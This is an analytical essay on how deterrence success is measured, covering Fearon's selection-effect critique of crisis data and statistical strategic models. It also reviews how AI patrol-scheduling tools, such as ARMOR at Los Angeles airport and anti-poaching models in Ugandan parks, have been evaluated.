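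Huth and Russett coded Munich as a failure because of the concessions. Lebow and Stein first split the crisis into two encounters and found a partial success, but later recoded it as a single failure. According to Fearon, they did not explain why. The two teams then agreed that deterrence had failed, but still disagreed about whether Britain had been a defender at all. Their agreement rests on a convention for coding mixed outcomes, and doesn't show how much of Hitler's restraint came from the threat and how much from being given the Sudetenland.

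Such conventions can change the success rate substantially. In a hypothetical set of ten crises, four end in an attack, three end with no attack and no concessions, and three end with no attack but some concessions by the defender. The success rate is 60% if the last three count as successes and 30% if they count as failures. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which presents a later data set covering 1895 to 1985, treats compromise as a midpoint between the two. If a midpoint is worth half a success, the rate is 45%. This is a reasonable way to record a mixed outcome, but it gives the same score to a defender who surrenders a province and one who agrees to a conference.

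Fearon's more basic objection is to the question Lebow and Stein usually ask, which is whether the challenger would have attacked if the defender had made no threat. A challenger that can get what it wants by frightening its neighbour has little reason to start a war. For example, the neighbour might hand over two provinces without a threat from the defender, but only one if the defender makes one. The challenger doesn't attack in either case, but the threat saves a province.

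That is not a deterrence success by the definition used so far, since no attack would have occurred without the threat. One could widen the definition to cover demands as well as attacks, and Lebow and Stein's wording, "an attack or a proscribed action", already covers both. But this makes the counterfactual harder, because the analyst must estimate how much the neighbour would have conceded under less protection and decide how large a difference counts.

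A country may also hold back because its forces aren't ready, as Indonesia may have done in the dispute over western New Guinea. President Sukarno threatened to take the territory from the Netherlands by force. Lebow and Stein recount that his chief of staff, General Nasution, warned that an invasion was impossible before the middle of 1962 because the forces needed time to prepare and to absorb new equipment. The two countries reached a political settlement before the Indonesian military thought it was ready. Either Dutch threats or Indonesia's lack of readiness could explain why it didn't invade before the settlement, and afterwards it had no need to.

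Concessions may also be secret, so documents released later can change how a case is interpreted. George argued early on that President Kennedy had been willing to make substantial concessions to end the Cuban Missile Crisis peacefully, and Levy reports that documents released later supported George's argument. A researcher who worked only from Kennedy's public warnings and the naval blockade would have given the threats too much credit.

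### What the archives can settle

In 1946 the Soviet Union was pressing Turkey over the Straits, the passage between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and the United States backed Turkey. The Soviet Union did not attack, but that was a success for deterrence only if it had intended to. Both teams used archives to try to determine whether it had.

Huth and Russett used British intelligence reports from the Foreign Office archives to establish what Soviet forces did in March 1946. They concluded that the troop movements and Soviet verbal threats were consistent with a possible intention to use force. Lebow and Stein cited official American papers from the same year and the work of later historians. Two of these historians, Harry Howard and Anthony De Luca, mention no impending Soviet attack. They describe the Soviet pressure on Turkey as purely diplomatic and offer evidence that the Turks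 saw it that way too.

Huth and Russett answered that Turkish and American opinions about Soviet intentions were irrelevant to the coding, and that only Soviet behaviour should count. They were right that a Turkish official's opinion is evidence of what Turkey believed, and that he could have been mistaken. But his opinion is also some evidence of Soviet intentions, since Turkish officials had every reason to watch Moscow closely. "Consistent with a possible intention" is also a weak standard. We would expect troops near the border whether Moscow planned to invade or wanted to frighten Turkey into an agreement. De Luca thought that earlier accounts had underrated Soviet worries about an attack on Soviet territory, which would also explain the troop movements. Because the movements are about equally likely under all of these explanations, they don't help much in choosing between them.

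Neither team cited a Soviet record of the decision. The British reports can show, at best, where Soviet units went. A Soviet invasion plan would be stronger evidence, though general staffs write plans for many wars that their governments never mean to start. The best evidence would be an order to attack by a certain date, followed by minutes in which Soviet leaders cancelled it and gave the American position as their reason. Even then, they might have cancelled it the following week anyway, for other reasons.

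Minutes of that kind would still need careful reading. Achen and Snidal warned that decision makers' reports of their own thinking are so unreliable that researchers should discount them far more than common sense suggests. They wrote a reconstruction of Kennedy's reasoning that fitted rational deterrence theory, then explained that it was no evidence for the theory, because anyone could produce such a story and it would always be flimsy without other evidence.

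The date of a statement matters too. Lebow and his critics argued over whether Egypt's President Nasser had believed in 1967 that Israel would fight. Nasser reportedly put the chance of an Israeli attack at 80% or more, but *Rational Deterrence Theory Revisited* points out that he made this estimate just before the attack. It does not show what he believed earlier in the crisis, when he decided to mobilise his army and when an Israeli warning would have had to work.

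Research can still correct how a case was coded, sometimes by showing that a supposed threat was something else. Huth and Russett had included Italy's 1935 invasion of Ethiopia among their cases because they believed British naval movements in the Mediterranean were partly a deterrent bluff. They dropped it after naval historians persuaded them that the ships were most likely a precaution against an Italian attack on the British fleet. Without the naval movements, Britain had given only one verbal warning and had made hardly any attempt at deterrence.

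By the mid-1990s some researchers were frustrated with lists of deterrence successes and failures. *Rational Deterrence Theory Revisited* called the argument over them counterproductive, since each side could produce evidence for its own reading. It tested other predictions on 28 crises involving the superpowers. One was that direct confrontations between nuclear powers should end in a draw. Only four of the eleven relevant crises ended in a compromise or stalemate, while the other seven had a winner and a loser. This kind of test does not require knowing whether the losing side would have attacked, but it still draws all its cases from crises.

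## Why can the most credible threats look the least effective?

Rational deterrence theory predicts that more credible threats deter more often. An obvious test is to check whether defenders' more credible threats failed less often in past crises. But Fearon argues that in crises the more credible threats should fail more often, even if every government behaves as the theory predicts.

### How challengers select themselves

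The simplest form of the theory covers only the challenger's decision to attack and the defender's decision to fight. Fearon also includes the earlier threat and counterthreat, much as Quackenbush's game does. A challenger deciding whether to attack has already chosen to start the crisis, with some idea of how the defender would respond.

Suppose a government wants a neighbour's province, and the neighbour has a powerful ally. If everyone expects the ally to stay out, threatening the neighbour carries little risk. Even governments that would never fight over the province may try it, since they can back down if the ally steps in after all. If everyone expects the ally to fight, these governments don't make the threat. Those that still do tend to have high resolve, meaning they would rather fight than accept the settlement on offer. The ally's counterthreat is then highly credible, but it is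 aimed at the challengers that are hardest to stop.

Fearon argues that the counterthreat's extra credibility does not make up for the challenger's extra determination, because the challenger had already allowed for the counterthreat before it started the crisis. The counterthreat therefore has no added effect when it comes.

Defenders also choose when to make counterthreats. Bluffing against a determined challenger is dangerous, so a defender that makes a counterthreat in such a crisis usually means it. Against an opportunist, even a defender that doesn't want to fight may make one, hoping that a show of force will be enough. Credible counterthreats therefore tend to occur in the crises where they are least likely to work. This is a correlation across crises, and credibility does not cause the failures. Against any given challenger, a more credible threat should still work better.

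Fearon's earlier article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, also considers the extreme case of a world without uncertainty. If the challenger knows that the defender will resist, it makes a threat only if it is willing to go to war, so every counterthreat fails. A historian of that world would find a success rate of zero in crises, however many challenges general deterrence had prevented.

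### Audience costs

Challengers select themselves in this way only if making a threat is risky for a government that doesn't intend to fight. Otherwise an opportunist could always make the threat and back down without consequence. Fearon attributes this risk to audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they make a public threat and then back down. The audience can be a whole electorate or a politburo, and it may forgive a leader who quietly drops a dispute but punish one who mobilises the army and then backs down.

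The penalty for backing down from a threat mainly discourages governments that are not prepared to fight from making one, because those that are prepared don't expect to incur it. A threat can therefore reveal something about a government's intentions. A statement that a government can abandon without penalty reveals nothing, because an opportunist can make it as easily as a determined government can.

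Fearon accepts that audience costs are sometimes low or absent. The public in a small country may applaud a leader for standing up to a bully even if the leader later retreats. In the autumn of 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, it was hard to tell from Saddam Hussein's statements whether he would fight, partly because nobody knew whether bluffing would hurt him politically at home.

### One change, three verdicts

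An example with invented numbers shows how much a threat's apparent effectiveness can depend on what we count. The example is much cruder than Fearon's model because it treats the defender's response as a fixed probability and assumes that a defender that resists will also fight if attacked.

Suppose 900 governments are each considering a demand. Winning a concession is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and backing down after the defender resists costs 1. The governments differ in how they value war. Some would dread it (−2), others would like it as much as a concession (1), and the rest are spread evenly in between. Call a government's value for war w and the probability that the defender resists r. If the governments estimate r correctly, the expected value of making a challenge is

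(1 − r) × 1 + r × (w or −1, whichever is higher).

If r is 0.4, even a government that plans to back down expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than the 0 it gets by not challenging, so all 900 challenge. The defenders give in to 540 and resist 360. A third of those 360 would rather back down than fight, so 120 retreat and 240 go to war.

If r rises to 0.6, a government that plans to back down expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it does not make the challenge. A government that plans to fight makes the challenge only if 0.4 + 0.6w is above zero, so w must be above −2/3, which is true of 500 of the 900. The defenders give in to 200 of these and resist the other 300, all of which go to war.

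| | Resistance has probability 0.4 | Resistance has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that make a challenge | 900 (100%) | 500 (56%) |
| Challengers that win a concession | 540 | 200 |
| Challengers that back down when the defender resists | 120 of 360 (33%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |
| Wars | 240 (27% of governments) | 300 (33% of governments) |

Someone who counts challenges would conclude that deterrence had become much stronger, while someone who counts wars would conclude that things had become somewhat worse. Someone who studies only the crises in which the defender resisted would conclude that deterrence had stopped working, since its success rate fell from 33% to zero.

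Wars increase because the defenders now resist more often. The higher probability of resistance deters 400 governments, preventing the 40 wars they would have fought at the lower probability. But the other 500 make the challenge in either case, and their wars rise from 200 to 300. Whether the defenders are better off depends on how they weigh 60 more wars against 340 fewer concessions.

The exact pattern depends on the numbers. The success rate drops to zero as soon as r passes 0.5, the point at which challenging and then retreating stops being worthwhile. Above 0.5, the number of wars stays at 300 because the fall in challenges exactly offsets the rise in resistance. With a different spread of values for war, the number of wars could fall as r rises.

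The selection effect disappears without the audience cost. If backing down carries no penalty, no government can lose by challenging, so all 900 challenge at either value of r. Two-thirds of them value war below zero and back down whenever the defender resists, so the success rate is 67% in both columns.

### The test on 58 crises

In *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, Fearon tested the argument on Huth and Russett's 58 crises. He could not observe what each challenger had expected, so he used facts visible before the crisis, such as whether the defender and the protégé had an alliance. If alliances make defenders more likely to fight, challengers should know this, and only the determined ones should threaten an allied country. Alliances should therefore be associated with the success of general deterrence but the failure of immediate deterrence. More broadly, any fact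 visible beforehand that predicts that the defender will fight should also predict that its threat during the crisis will fail.

The prediction is different for evidence that appears only during the crisis, such as the defender matching the challenger's mobilisation. This evidence can't have influenced the decision to start the crisis, so it should correlate positively with successful deterrence, as in the ordinary theory.

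Fearon used four measures of the defender's interest in the protégé. He first checked whether each one predicted that the defender would fight, using the 24 crises in which the challenger went ahead. He then compared each measure, across all 58 crises, with whether the defender's threat succeeded. The last column below comes from a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success with other factors held constant. A positive coefficient means better odds.

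| Measure of the defender's interest | Correlation with the defender fighting | Correlation with success of the threat | Regression coefficient for success (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the protégé | 0.17 | −0.12 | −7.27 (3.33) |
| Shared border, or only a short stretch of water between them | 0.44 | −0.17 | −2.11 (1.75) |
| Protégé's share of the defender's trade | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.98 (0.45) |
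| Defender's share of the protégé's arms supplies | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 (0.19) |

On three of the four measures, defenders that scored higher were more likely to fight, but their threats were less likely to work. The pattern was the opposite for arms supplies. Defenders that supplied more arms were less likely to fight, but their threats were more likely to work. Fearon suggests that governments sometimes send weapons as a cheap substitute for fighting. For example, the Soviet Union had armed Vietnam heavily but did not fight China on its behalf in 1979.

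Trade is an exception, which Fearon calls an anomaly. It predicts both that the defender will fight and that its threat will work, as the ordinary theory would expect. If this isn't a statistical accident, challengers were apparently overlooking a useful clue about who would fight.

The evidence for the reversals is fairly weak. The simple correlations with success are small enough to arise easily by chance in 58 cases. The alliance coefficient is more than twice its standard error, but it implies that an alliance divides the odds of success by more than 1,000, which is hard to believe. A regression that estimates ten coefficients from 58 crises can easily produce estimates this extreme, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

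### Why military strength is different

Fearon predicts that a defender's military strength will be associated with successful crisis threats and an alliance with failed ones, though both should make a challenger expect resistance. The difference arises because a challenger can choose what to quarrel about. It will avoid a strong defender's vital interests and probe where it doubts that the defender cares enough to fight. A firm response then gives the challenger new information, and it often retreats.

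The results are consistent with this. When a minor power challenged a major power's protégé, the defender's threat succeeded in 18 of 20 crises. In the other 38 crises it succeeded in 16, or 42%. (The article prints "34", but the total of 58 crises implies 38.) After 1945, threats succeeded in 12 of 15 crises when the defender had nuclear weapons and in two of nine when it did not.

These figures can't show why strength helps, because the ordinary theory also predicts that strong defenders will succeed, since the challenger sees that it is outgunned and gives up. Fearon finds this explanation implausible for minor powers, which would have to overlook a great power's army until after they had provoked it. He relies instead on what the disputes were about. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with the country it was protecting, compared with five of the nine defenders without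 nuclear weapons. He thinks a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger in at most two cases, Berlin in 1948 and Quemoy and Matsu in 1954–55.

One of the 18 successes is the 1961 crisis in which Qasim claimed Kuwait just after it became independent from Britain. If he was probing to see whether Britain still cared, the crisis fits Fearon's account well. But this reading requires a judgement about what Qasim expected.

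The third prediction is that a defender's threat is less likely to work between rivals that have already been through a crisis together. Such rivals have shown that they care enough about some issue to risk a confrontation, so a government that makes a new challenge should expect resistance. Fearon reports failures in 2 of 18 crises between rivals without this history and 18 of 40 between rivals with it. These add up to only 20 of the 24 failures, so at least one count must be wrong, but the second group has the higher failure rate even if all four missing failures belong to the first.

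Huth had read the same data as evidence about reputation. He found that threats were less likely to work if the defender had bullied the challenger or given in to it in their previous crisis. Fearon points out that Huth was comparing these cases with pairs that had no previous crisis. When Fearon compared the different ways of handling the earlier crisis with each other, the differences were small enough to arise by chance about one time in three. The data therefore don't show that a defender's earlier behaviour mattered, although they don't rule it out.

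### July 1914 and Venezuela

Fearon also compares two crises that Germany helped to start. In July 1914, after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Germany backed Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. Leaders in Berlin and Vienna were almost certain that Serbia would fight, and they knew that Russia might too. According to his assistant's diary, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg thought a local war was about as likely as a continental war against Russia and France. He considered British intervention possible but less likely.

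If the selection argument is right, Serbia's threat should have been the most credible and the least likely to work, Britain's the least credible and the most likely to work, and Russia's in between. The record roughly fits this. Serbia mobilised almost immediately, but this surprised nobody and had no effect. German leaders took Russia's military preparations seriously, but Bethmann responded mainly by trying to put the blame for the war on Russia. German leaders tended to discount Britain's early signals, but after the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, gave a clearer warning on 29 July, Bethmann cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint. By then Austria was too committed to change course quickly, and Bethmann gave up when he learned of Russia's mobilisation.

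The American threat against Germany in the 1903 Venezuela dispute was less credible than Russia's threat in 1914, but it worked. Germany was using gunboats to press Venezuela to pay its debts and compensate German citizens for property lost in a civil war. The United States had told Germany that it would not oppose the use of force as long as Germany took no territory. The United States then concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean while President Theodore Roosevelt issued veiled warnings, and Germany agreed to arbitration. Roosevelt probably would not have gone to war over Venezuelan debts, and historians still disagree about whether he really threatened to.

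A simpler explanation is that Germany cared more about its position in Europe than about Venezuelan debts. Fearon would agree, but he also explains why the stakes differed. Germany expected no American resistance, so it was willing to start a dispute over something minor, whereas it would risk a crisis that might bring in Russia only for something important. He calls the evidence from 1914 supportive rather than decisive, partly because it depends on what an earlier and stronger British warning would have done.

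### Lebow and Stein's result again

Lebow and Stein blamed the failure of crisis threats on leaders' psychology. Fearon thinks the success rate they found, at most two in ten, is roughly what one should expect if leaders are rational. Lebow and Stein kept only the crises with the most serious threats, which also had the most determined challengers.

The same thing happens in the illustration. Across the two columns, the defender resisted in 660 crises and the challenger then backed down in 120 of them, a success rate of 18%. A researcher who discarded the crises in which resistance had seemed less likely would be left with 300 crises and no successes, even though no government misread anything.

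This shows that Lebow and Stein's result doesn't require misperception, though leaders may still have misperceived. Both explanations predict a low rate, so choosing between them requires a prediction on which they differ, such as the reversals Fearon looked for in his earlier article.

### Two decisions in one process

Fearon thinks general and immediate deterrence concern two decisions in a single process, first whether to make a challenge, then whether to attack after seeing the defender's response. In his view, researchers misdescribe this relationship when they treat crises as a biased sample of all deterrence, as they often do. If bias were the only problem, one could try to correct for it and recover the true success rate, much as a pollster gives extra weight to groups that rarely answer the phone.

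The same fact can affect the two decisions in opposite ways. In the illustration, raising the probability of resistance keeps 400 governments from making a challenge and lowers the success rate in crises to zero. Both results are correct measures of different effects, not distorted estimates of a single effect of credibility on deterrence.

Mixing up the two decisions could lead to bad advice. An analyst who noticed that threats made during crises fail more often when they are meant to protect allies, or an AI planner trained only on crisis records, might recommend ending alliances to strengthen deterrence. If Fearon is right, ending them would invite more challenges, many from opportunists who would back down easily. The success rate of threats in crises could then rise even as the former ally faced more challenges.

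### Statistical models of both sides' choices

Researchers often respond to selection by limiting their claims to the sample they studied. Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, explains when this works. A drug trial that enrols only men can give the right answer for men. But if whatever brings cases into the sample is also related to the outcome, an estimate of what causes the outcome can be wrong even for that sample. A regression on crises may therefore misjudge the effect of an alliance in those crises.

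Economists have long used selection models for such problems. These typically have one equation for how a case enters the sample and another for how it ends, and they allow the unobserved influences on the two to be correlated. Signorino objects that the first equation usually just adds up a list of factors, while a challenger deciding whether to attack has to think ahead. In his strategic model, it attacks if

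(chance that the defender fights × value of war) + (chance that it gives in × value of winning without a war)

is greater than the value of leaving things as they are. The chance that the defender fights comes from a second equation for the defender's own choice.

Signorino compared a strategic model with an ordinary selection model on simulated data in which states both thought ahead and had correlated hidden motives. Each model left out one of these features. The selection model did clearly better only when the hidden part of the states' motives varied ten times as much as the observable part. In most other conditions, the strategic model came closer to the true probabilities. He concedes that critics could say the test favored the strategic model, since he designed the simulated states to behave strategically.

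Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, later applied a strategic model to Huth and Russett's 58 crises. Their results support Fearon's argument about alliances. An alliance made the defender more willing to fight, but challengers facing an alliance also placed a higher value on war. In a scenario where the defender's side was slightly stronger and had no alliance, the model put the chance of deterrence success at 76%. Adding an alliance cut this to about zero and made war almost certain. Signorino and Tarar say this surprising result may be a selection effect like the one Fearon described.

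They also found that strengthening the defender can make war more likely before it makes it less likely. When the defender's side has far fewer troops at the front than the attacker, it will probably give in, so there is an attack but no war. With more troops, it becomes willing to fight before it is strong enough to deter the attack. In a scenario where most other factors favoured the attacker, the risk of war began to fall only once the defender's side had about one and a half times as many troops at the front as the attacker. Wars increase in the illustration for a similar reason.

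The evidence on audience costs, the domestic penalties leaders face for backing down, was mixed. Democratic defenders were more likely to fight for their protégés, which fits the idea that these penalties are larger for elected leaders. But democratic challengers were also more inclined to accept the status quo, which doesn't fit unless voters also punish leaders for starting wars.

On nuclear weapons, Signorino and Tarar come close to contradicting Fearon. They find that a defender's nuclear weapons make it more willing to fight and lower the challenger's value for war, so the weapons deter directly. For the Berlin blockade, their model predicts that without nuclear weapons the United States would almost certainly have surrendered the city. Fearon instead attributes most of nuclear defenders' success to their being challenged on minor issues. The model can't rule this out, because it doesn't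 include the challenger's decision to make a threat.

Signorino and Tarar illustrate the effect of troop numbers with two clashes between the Soviet Union and Japan on the border of Manchukuo, the Japanese puppet state in north-east China. In 1937, Japan matched the Soviet forces at the front and the Soviet Union withdrew. In 1938, Japan had only half as many troops there, and fighting followed. The other factors were nearly the same, and the model predicted both outcomes after they removed the two cases from the data. But they also mention that a historian speculated that the Soviet Union chose 1938 because Japan's army was tied down in China. If so, Japan's weakness helped cause the crisis as well as decide its outcome.

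The model correctly classifies 93% of the outcomes in the 58 crises. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the model has 21 coefficients and the researchers had already dropped the variables that didn't help.

Vesna Danilovic's *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* used new data and hypotheses designed to allow for challengers' unobservable expectations. Its results support the prediction that more powerful states are less likely to give way, and alliances predicted behaviour more reliably than earlier work had assumed. But of the three outcomes it distinguishes, only compromise was strongly associated with the balance of power. This makes it harder to accept a simple rule that the stronger side's threats succeed, whichever explanation one prefers.

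Sweijs and Bertolini go further and say large regression studies cannot escape selection bias. Strategic models can account for choices that appear in the data, such as the decisions to attack and to fight back. But Huth and Russett's data don't cover the decision to make a threat. Signorino and Tarar say that to include it, researchers would need to collect far more data and identify governments that considered making a challenge but decided against it.

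## How have AI systems that plan deterrent patrols been evaluated?

The people who build AI planning tools for armed forces can't identify the governments that decided against a challenge either. Defense One (2025) reported that Thunderforge, an American prototype, would help US commands in the Pacific and Europe plan campaigns and allocate resources across a theatre. In January 2026 a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, announced two more tools. Agent Network will recommend courses of action to commanders; MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported that it began in June. Project Grant is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", but the memo does not explain what those results are. Officials are told to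 measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them, and their "mission impact", which the memo leaves undefined. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system*, reported that the Air Force first used WarMatrix, an AI wargaming system, in March and praised its transparency, auditability and speed. None of these documents gives a measure of deterrence, though one may exist out of public view, since the memo has a classified annex. In November, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the office running the projects had become the Super Intelligence Office and removed details of its priorities from its website.

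### A random schedule that attackers can study

Fuller evaluations exist for programs that plan patrols on a much smaller scale. The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used the ARMOR scheduling program since August 2007. Before then, they kept one checkpoint in place all day and moved it the next day in a fixed, repeating sequence, so anyone who watched long enough could predict where it would be. ARMOR randomises the schedule but gives more cover to the most important targets.

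ARMOR treats airport patrols as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing. The police commit to probabilities, such as a dog team at a certain terminal on 40% of mornings. An attacker can learn these probabilities by watching the airport, but can't know where the dogs will be on a particular morning. The attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff. The police may face several types of attacker with different payoffs, and know only roughly how common each type is. ARMOR looks for the probabilities that work best for the police when each type of attacker picks its best target, and draws each day's schedule from them. Security experts supply the payoffs.

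Suppose an airport has two terminals and one dog team. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at the busy terminal and 1 at the quiet one, the attacker loses 1 if caught, and the police lose whatever the attacker gains. If the dogs divide their days evenly, the attacker chooses the busy terminal and expects 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1. If the dogs spend two-thirds of their days at the busy terminal, the attacker expects 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 there and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 at the quiet one. This is the best the police can do, because any other division would let the attacker expect more than 1/3 at one of the terminals.

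In this example the attacker has to attack something. The schedule can make the attack less rewarding, but it cannot prevent one.

### What the evaluators measured instead

In their 2010 evaluation, Taylor and colleagues include the number of abandoned attacks among the things worth knowing about a security system. Since they cannot count these, they rely on other evidence, starting with comparisons inside the game model. In that model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a better result than six teams placed uniformly at random. But ARMOR chooses the schedule that scores best in this model, so it was very likely to outperform other schedules there. The comparison measures how big its advantage would be if real attackers had the payoffs that the experts gave them.

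Taylor and colleagues also checked how much ARMOR's strategy depends on those payoffs. When they quadrupled the police's penalty for a successful attack, the strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. But they warn that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can produce arbitrary changes in the best schedule.

Laboratory games tested whether people behave like the attackers in the model. Volunteers tried to steal gold from pirates, whose guarding strategy stood in for the patrols at the airport terminals. The researchers told the volunteers the payoffs, varied how much they could learn about the guarding strategy, and paid them based on their performance. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones in every condition. This is better evidence than the model alone, because people do not always choose the option with the highest expected payoff. But the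 volunteers came from a different population than real attackers, and the experiment measured how well they did as thieves, not whether a patrol would persuade someone to give up an attack.

The operational evidence consists mainly of seizures. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. One vehicle contained 22 guns. Taylor and colleagues call these figures inconclusive but encouraging, and think the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate. That rate is hard to estimate without knowing how many armed people drove past, and some drivers with a gun in the car presumably had no plan to attack an airport. Seizures are also an odd measure of deterrence, because a checkpoint that deterred everyone from bringing a gun would find none. A rise in seizures could mean that the police had become better at searching or that fewer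 people were deterred.

Experts judged ARMOR favourably. The airport's police director said it "makes travelers safer", and Israeli security specialists considered it a key part of the airport's defences. The police could override its schedules but did not. This approval is some evidence in ARMOR's favour, since specialists would probably notice an obvious flaw, but Taylor and colleagues admit that it doesn't help much in measuring the benefit. One of the assistant chiefs told Congress that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, in part because of ARMOR. A larger security budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one, so any improvement over that period would not be due to ARMOR alone.

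This evidence gives good reason to prefer ARMOR to the old repeating sequence. Taylor and colleagues agree, but they list the lack of an effective measure of deterrence as a weakness of their evaluation.

### Letting the modelled attacker stay home

They suggest bringing deterrence into the model by giving attackers a "stay home" option with a neutral payoff. If that payoff is 0, the attacker in the two-terminal example still attacks, because the expected payoff from attacking is 1/3. Suppose capture instead has a payoff of −3 rather than −1, and the dogs keep the same schedule. The attacker now expects 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 3 = −1 at the busy terminal and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3 at the quiet one, and so stays home. With no dogs, the same attacker would have gone to the busy terminal and gained 3. We can count this as a deterrence success because the model lets us compare what the attacker does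 with and without patrols.

However, the count depends on what the experts believe about attackers. If they think that 70% of attackers would lose 3 from capture and 30% would lose 1, the deterrent effect, d, is 70%. If they lower the first figure to 40%, d falls to 40%, though nothing at the airport has changed. Taylor and colleagues note that some attackers may be set on attacking at any cost, and propose giving these a large penalty for staying home, but someone still has to estimate how many there are. The model also does not estimate the baseline risk, which is how often anyone considers attacking the airport.

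The option can still help compare schedules, since it can show that one would deter a certain type of attacker and another would not. Taylor and colleagues propose it but report no results. They also suggest letting modelled attackers choose a different target, and counting an attacker who goes elsewhere as a success because the airport's police are there to protect the airport. That is reasonable for a single airport, but a government responsible for all the targets would want to know where the attacker went.

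### Snares in two Ugandan parks

Wildlife researchers have studied this question with records of real offences. In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) used patrol records from 2010 to 2016 for two Ugandan national parks, Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls, where poachers set wire snares and rangers remove the ones they find. The researchers divided each park into one-square-kilometre cells. For each cell and period, they calculated how many kilometres rangers had walked and how many signs of illegal activity, mostly snares, they had found.

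More patrolling in a given month adds detections to these records because rangers find more snares, but it may also reduce detections the next month by deterring poachers. Earlier research had confused the two effects. One study found that detections fell when rangers patrolled a cell heavily one month and lightly the next. This drop could occur without any deterrence, because lighter patrols find fewer snares. For example, if the cell always contains 20 snares, and rangers find 10% of them on heavy patrols and 5% on light ones, detections fall from two to one.

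Xu and colleagues separated the two effects with a logistic model, in which the log-odds of detecting illegal activity in cell i are

aᵢ + β × current effort + γ × past effort.

For each cell, the model learns a constant aᵢ that represents how attractive the cell is to poachers, for example because it has many antelope or lies near a road. β captures how current patrols affect detection, and γ is the estimate of deterrence. In the results for Queen Elizabeth below, the last column converts γ into the change in the odds of a detection when past effort is one standard deviation higher.

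| Past effort measured over | Detections counted over | Current effort (β) | Past effort (γ) | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.074 | −0.165 | −15% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0.685 | −0.077 | −7% |
| 1 year | 1 month | 1.061 | −0.217 | −20% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 0.676 | −0.042 | −4% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2.159 | −0.306 | −26% |

Every coefficient on past effort is negative, as expected if patrols deter poachers. Past effort also has a much smaller effect than current effort, which nearly triples the odds in the first row. An analyst who ignored the difference between finding snares and preventing them could easily conclude that patrols attract poachers.

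The three coefficients on past effort for Murchison Falls are also negative, but they add little independent support. They match three of the Queen Elizabeth results to within 0.003, even though two of the three pairs cover different lengths of time. Results from two separate parks would rarely be this close, and Xu and colleagues do not explain the match.

### Other explanations for the decline

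The study is observational, and rangers choose where to patrol partly by where they expect to find snares. The constant for each cell accounts for places that always attract poachers, but not for temporary changes in snaring. If rangers go to a cell after a burst of snaring that would have ended anyway, the decline will look like an effect of the patrols.

Removing snares could also lower later detections without deterring anyone, because a snare removed in March can't be found in April. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that rangers remove only about 10% of snares, which limits this effect. But the estimated effects over one and three months are only 15% and 7%, so snare removal could account for a fair part of them.

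In a second model, Xu and colleagues replaced past patrol effort with past detections. They reasoned that poachers seldom see rangers but will notice a missing snare. Of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth, 2,063 were of poaching, and rangers encountered poachers in only 111 of those. The coefficients were again negative, and in six of eight comparisons they were larger in magnitude than those for past effort. Xu and colleagues conclude that confiscating snares deters more poaching than walking does, which would let a park deter more poaching without hiring more rangers.

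This result needs particular caution because the model compares each cell with its own average. If one period in a short record has more detections than average, others must have fewer, so the model tends to show a drop after each detection even if poachers ignore the rangers. The problem is worst with yearly data, where seven years of records leave at most six comparisons per cell. The yearly coefficients are also the largest.

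*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by largely the same team, reports that the coefficients on current and past effort in Queen Elizabeth are statistically significant at the 5% level. That makes chance a less likely explanation but does not address the other two. The paper is also not an independent replication, since it uses the same park's records and gives the same estimates.

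### Where the poachers went

Both articles also report displacement, meaning that poachers deterred from one place move to another. The 2020 version added the number of past detections in neighbouring cells to the model and found positive coefficients, from 0.383 to 0.562, so a cell tended to have more poaching if its neighbours had more in the previous period. Poachers moving away from patrols would produce this pattern, but so would poaching spreading through a district for reasons unrelated to the rangers.

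The 2021 version used a better measure, past patrol effort in the neighbouring cells. Its coefficients were also positive, at 0.696 for the eight surrounding cells and 0.392 and 0.518 for wider areas. The coefficient on the cell's own past effort was about −0.1. Some of the neighbour effect probably comes from rangers heading for districts where poaching was already increasing. Taken literally, the coefficients would mean that more patrolling across the whole park increases poaching, because the neighbour effect outweighs the deterrent effect within each cell, which is hard to believe.

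Displacement is still a plausible explanation, and it would mean that a drop in snares in one cell overstates the benefit to the park. If patrols prevent ten snares in a cell and eight reappear next door, the park has only two fewer snares. Xu and colleagues argue that displacement does not make patrols futile, since rangers may want to clear poachers out of an especially valuable habitat. They do not determine how many poachers give up altogether.

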